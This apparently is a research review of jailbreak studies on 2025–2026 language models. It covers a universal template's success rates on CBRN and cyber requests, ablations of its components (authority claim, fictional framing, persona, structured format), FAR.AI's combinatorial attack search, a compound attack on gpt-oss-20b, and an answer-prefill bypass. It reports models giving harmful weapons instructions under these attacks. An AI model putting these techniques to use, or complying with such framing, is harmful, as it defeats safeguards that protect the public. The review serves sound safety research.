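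## One universal template taken apart on models of 2025 and 2026

Most tests of separate components cover only a few models, so it is hard to tell whether a component matters on all models or only on the ones tested. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, tested one template on 23 models from seven companies, then removed its six components one at a time on some of those models. The companies were Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.AI. The tests did not include OpenAI's models.

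The template began as a prompt for generating training data. In September 2025, Barton-Cooper found that a few hours of changes turned it into a jailbreak that accepts any request. It combines techniques that other researchers had already described, including an authority claim, fictional framing, a persona and a structured format. Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026 but withheld the template's text and did not identify the components in the ablation.

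### From 0% to 100%

The 179 requests came from ClearHarm, a dataset about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions, and only a full score of 1.0 counted as a success. The table gives the template's success rates on most of the models. "Without reasoning" means that reasoning was off or at the lowest level available.

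| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | no such mode |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
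| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

The nine most vulnerable models had success rates of 84% to 100%. Eight of them are at the top of the table, and the ninth is DeepSeek-R1, which ran only with reasoning (99.4%). A model with no successes in 179 requests could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.7%.

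An answer can get a full score and still be wrong. A biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the Gemini and Grok answers on biology and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed. The biologist also found that they gave extensive, actionable detail on high-risk topics.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the bare requests, mostly describing the information as public knowledge, but answered none when they were placed inside the template. The template apparently served as a warning sign for this model, as the old role-play templates did for the Llama models tested by Chu and colleagues.

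Newer models generally resisted the template better, but some companies may have fixed this particular weakness after Barton-Cooper began reporting it to them in September 2025. Grok 4 was among the most reliably jailbroken models that autumn, yet in later testing the template succeeded on only 11.2% of requests. The safeguards around a model can therefore change while its name stays the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

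### Removing one component at a time

Barton-Cooper ran the ablation with reasoning turned off, which was the setting with the higher average attack success rate. For each component, the table lists the models on which Barton-Cooper highlights it as important.

| Component | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash |
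| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 6 | None |

Component 1 had the largest average effect. Removing it lowered success by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the template succeeded on 47% of requests with only the other five components. Each version was tested on 179 requests, so the standard error of each drop is at most about 5 points, and the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

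The template therefore transferred much better than the effects of its components did. Even Google's models differed in which components mattered. The attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash depended mainly on component 1, while components 2, 3 and 4 mattered on Gemini 3 Flash and component 5 mattered on Gemini 3 Pro.

On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, components 1 and 2 were both vital. Removing component 1 alone took away 98 of the 100 points, so their effects cannot simply add up. The two must reinforce each other, at least on this model.

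Some of the differences between models may be a ceiling effect. Components 3, 4 and 5 stood out only on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, where the full template succeeded 71.5% and 56.4% of the time. On models where it succeeded almost every time, removing a moderately useful component could have little visible effect. A change in log-odds that lowers success from 71.5% to 25% would lower it from 99.4% only to 96%. A ceiling effect cannot explain the contrast for component 1, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with a slightly higher success rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell much further.

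Removing a component also shortened the prompt. Barton-Cooper acknowledges this problem but notes that large deletions had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and that the ranking of components varied by model. Each deletion shortened the prompt equally for every model, so length alone could explain the different rankings only if the models reacted differently to length.

Barton-Cooper had expected component 6 to matter, but removing it made no difference. It may be useless or only redundant. Removing it together with each of the other five in turn would distinguish the two cases.

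Only a full score counts as success, so it is also uncertain whether a component weakens refusal or only makes answers detailed enough to earn that score, as the demand for detail in AIM may do.

Barton-Cooper did not repeat the ablation on the newest models or with reasoning. It would have been uninformative on the Claude models with no successes, because removing components could not lower the success rate. The gap is more serious for Kimi K2.5, where reasoning cut the template's success by 76 points. The components that matter without reasoning may not be the ones behind the remaining successes.

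### When reasoning helps

Reasoning lowered attack success on most models that were partly vulnerable without it. It had little or no effect on the two DeepSeek models in the table, and success rose on both Gemini 2.5 models and Grok 4 Fast. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, success rose from 164 to 177 of the 179 requests, a larger increase than chance would normally produce.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the effect varies. Kimi K3 called the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. Kimi K2.5 still gave full-score answers to 42 requests. In those cases it wrote about 2.5 times as much reasoning, for example arguing that the information was already public. The summaries available for the Gemini 2.5 models show them planning a more detailed answer instead of questioning the request.

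Extra reasoning can therefore improve both a model's judgement and its harmful answers. If a model has already decided to comply, reasoning may turn a partial answer into one that gets a full score, so the increase on Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused less often. Barton-Cooper would need to report refusals separately to show whether it did.

The comparison is also uneven because reasoning could not be turned off completely in some models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a "low" reasoning setting in the no-reasoning condition, so turning reasoning off entirely might have shown a larger difference.

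### Separating the model from its filters

Companies that offer models through their own services can add filters that check the prompt, the reasoning or the answer. Users see only the combined result. If a filter checks prompts before they reach the model, then

success rate = share of prompts that pass × share of those that the model answers harmfully

Suppose a filter lets through 90% of prompts with a component but only 10% of those without it, and the model gives a harmful answer to half of the prompts it receives. Removing the component lowers the success rate from 45% to 5%, even though the component has no effect on how the model responds. An ablation would measure a real weakness in the system, but a developer might wrongly look for it in the model's training instead of the filter.

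Barton-Cooper counted empty replies as a rough sign of filtering. With the withheld template, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, returned an empty reply to 114 of the 179 prompts without reasoning and to all 179 with reasoning. The second result suggests that Meta also monitors the reasoning. But of the 65 prompts that got a non-empty reply without reasoning, only one got a full score, and a later check marked it as a probable false positive. The model itself, or a filter that sends an ordinary refusal, must have stopped nearly all the rest.

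The newer Claude models also seem to have more than one layer of protection. About half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet got empty replies, while Haiku 4.5 always replied but never gave a full-score answer. Haiku's result suggests that the model's own training protected it, though Anthropic could have replaced blocked answers with a standard refusal message. Grok returned empty replies to between 30% and 41% of bare requests but to none inside the template. The template therefore defeated Grok's first layer completely, and any resistance had to come from the model or a later check.

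The cause of the fall on Gemini 3.5 Flash from 15.6% to 2.8% is similarly uncertain. With reasoning, 115 of its 179 replies were shorter than 40 tokens, possibly because of a filter that reads the reasoning. Kimi K2.5 is better evidence that reasoning itself can restore refusal, because its weights are public and Barton-Cooper describes the most vulnerable open models as lacking external safeguards.

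Protection can also depend on the subject. Without reasoning, the template succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26 of 29 cyber requests but only 35 of the other 150. In the available parts of Grok's reasoning, a mention of a biological risk flag often came just before a refusal. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the end of 2025, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute had succeeded against every system it tested. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards.

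Comparisons between open and closed models do not isolate the effect of training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that tests closed models through their makers' own services and open models on local computers without safety classifiers. This matches how an attacker could use each model, but it gives the closed models the benefit of their classifiers. To measure the classifiers' effect, a company would have to run the same prompts on the same model with the classifiers on and off.

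Companies can also update filters after a model's release. But as FAR.AI notes in *Security Stress Test*, nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people already have, so a template that works on them can keep working indefinitely.

### Random combinations against an expert's choices

Barton-Cooper took apart one successful template. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead built 1,500 attacks for FAR.AI from 67 known techniques. Of these techniques, 23 are ways of embedding the request, 21 are additions such as personas and authority claims, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

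The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester specified another 500. Both sets covered the 23 ways of embedding the request about evenly, and neither adapted to a model's replies.

To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in stages. They first tried each one on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If a combination succeeded on at least half of the eight in an area, they tried it on 24 new requests there. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that area. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

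| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 77% of the expert ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model, which again suggests that companies protect some subjects better than others.

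Grok 4.5 almost completely resisted Barton-Cooper's template but was vulnerable to hundreds of FAR.AI's combinations. Resisting one template, even one that works on many other models, is therefore poor evidence that a model resists templates in general.

The counts are probably too low. Automated judges agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers but missed 23.6% of the true successes. If they missed the same share for a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests, its measured rate would be about 73%, below the threshold. False positives were much rarer, at 2.3%.

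Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest area. But a second estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming a success, is $206 for cyber, the highest among the four areas in which Grok had a known universal jailbreak. The ranking of the models is more stable than these figures.

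For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is at least about $14,000. None of the 1,000 random combinations was universal, but up to about 0.3% of all combinations still could be, or 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against well-defended models.

### Small average effects

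The random combinations also provide a rough measure of each technique's effect. For every technique, Timm and colleagues calculated

lift = success rate of combinations with it − success rate of combinations without it

The additions were drawn independently, so this is closer to a randomised experiment than Pan and colleagues' comparison of existing templates is. The expert's five most distinctive choices all had positive lifts, while five techniques the expert left out had lifts near or below zero. But the positive lifts were only a few points, far smaller than the difference between the random and expert sets.

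A small average effect does not show that a technique is unimportant in a well-chosen template, because its effect may depend on which other techniques are present. Suppose a technique raises success by 40 points, but only when two others are present, and each of those appears independently in a quarter of the combinations. Both appear together in one combination out of sixteen, so the technique's average lift is 40 / 16 = 2.5 points.

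How much each technique raised success also varied between models and subjects. Some helped fairly consistently on both Grok and Gemini, while others helped only in some subjects. This variation agrees with Barton-Cooper's ablation and extends it to reasoning models, since Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level.

### A compound attack with seven outcomes

The third test of combinations is much smaller. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested three components on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. One asks for a contrast between harmful and harmless answers, another assigns an expert persona, and the third tells the model to assess its own answer. The researchers prepared ten requests in each of seven categories of harm.

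| Components | Successful categories | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-assessment | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The percentages are shares of the seven categories, although the paper defines its success rate as a share of responses. If each category is one observation, a gap as large as 1 versus 5 successes out of seven would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Counting the 70 requests individually could give a more precise result, but the paper does not report how many succeeded.

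Shida and colleagues conclude that components that fail separately can succeed together, but they give no results for either the persona or self-assessment on its own. If self-assessment alone succeeded in five categories, the contrast would add nothing. The persona adds one category when combined with the contrast alone but none when self-assessment is also present, so it may be redundant in the full template.

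They attribute the result to overload, arguing that the extra tasks keep the model from applying its safety rules, but they did not measure this. A control could replace the self-assessment with an equally demanding task unrelated to the answer. If the attack success rate stayed high, overload would be a more plausible explanation. If it fell, the content of the self-assessment instruction would probably matter more.

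### Why designed combinations do better

Bugnot and colleagues found that automatically combining two rewritings rarely beat the better one alone, while the combinations here often worked extremely well. Part of the difference is in how success is judged, since FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks only have to reach 75%, even if one of their parts could do so alone.

A second rewriting often erases the first, but a template can combine techniques by keeping them in separate passages, where they can reinforce each other, as they did in the test by Chowdhury and colleagues.

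Selection is another likely reason. FAR.AI's expert consistently used techniques with a good record and left out those expected to fail, while the random search included techniques that reduced success. Barton-Cooper's template was refined for days before the main test. Researchers are also more likely to publish a template that works on many models than one that doesn't.

FAR.AI's results fit well with the idea that the expert did better by choosing better techniques. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with an area of harm, the success rates of random combinations and the expert's combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weak areas more effectively and did not find different kinds of weakness. But they did not test whether the choice of techniques was enough to explain the gap or whether the expert also arranged them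 better. If random combinations of only the expert's preferred techniques did as well as the expert's own combinations, the choice of techniques would explain the gap.

### Tests of the newest models

Companies have released several stronger models since these tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on three models from November 2026:

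| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are not comparable with those for the withheld template because Gray Swan used different requests and attacks, including some attacks that took several turns. The rates are also for a single attempt, so an attacker who can retry would succeed more often.

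People who can adapt their attacks also still find weaknesses. In a public competition run by Gray Swan from November 16 to 27, 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Resistance to ordinary templates may not extend to attackers who control how a model runs. With reasoning enabled, Kimi K3 gave no full-score answers to Barton-Cooper's template. But *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the later Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with nearly every request when FAR.AI wrote the opening of its answer. Barton-Cooper's ablation covers none of these newer models, so we don't know which components would matter on them.
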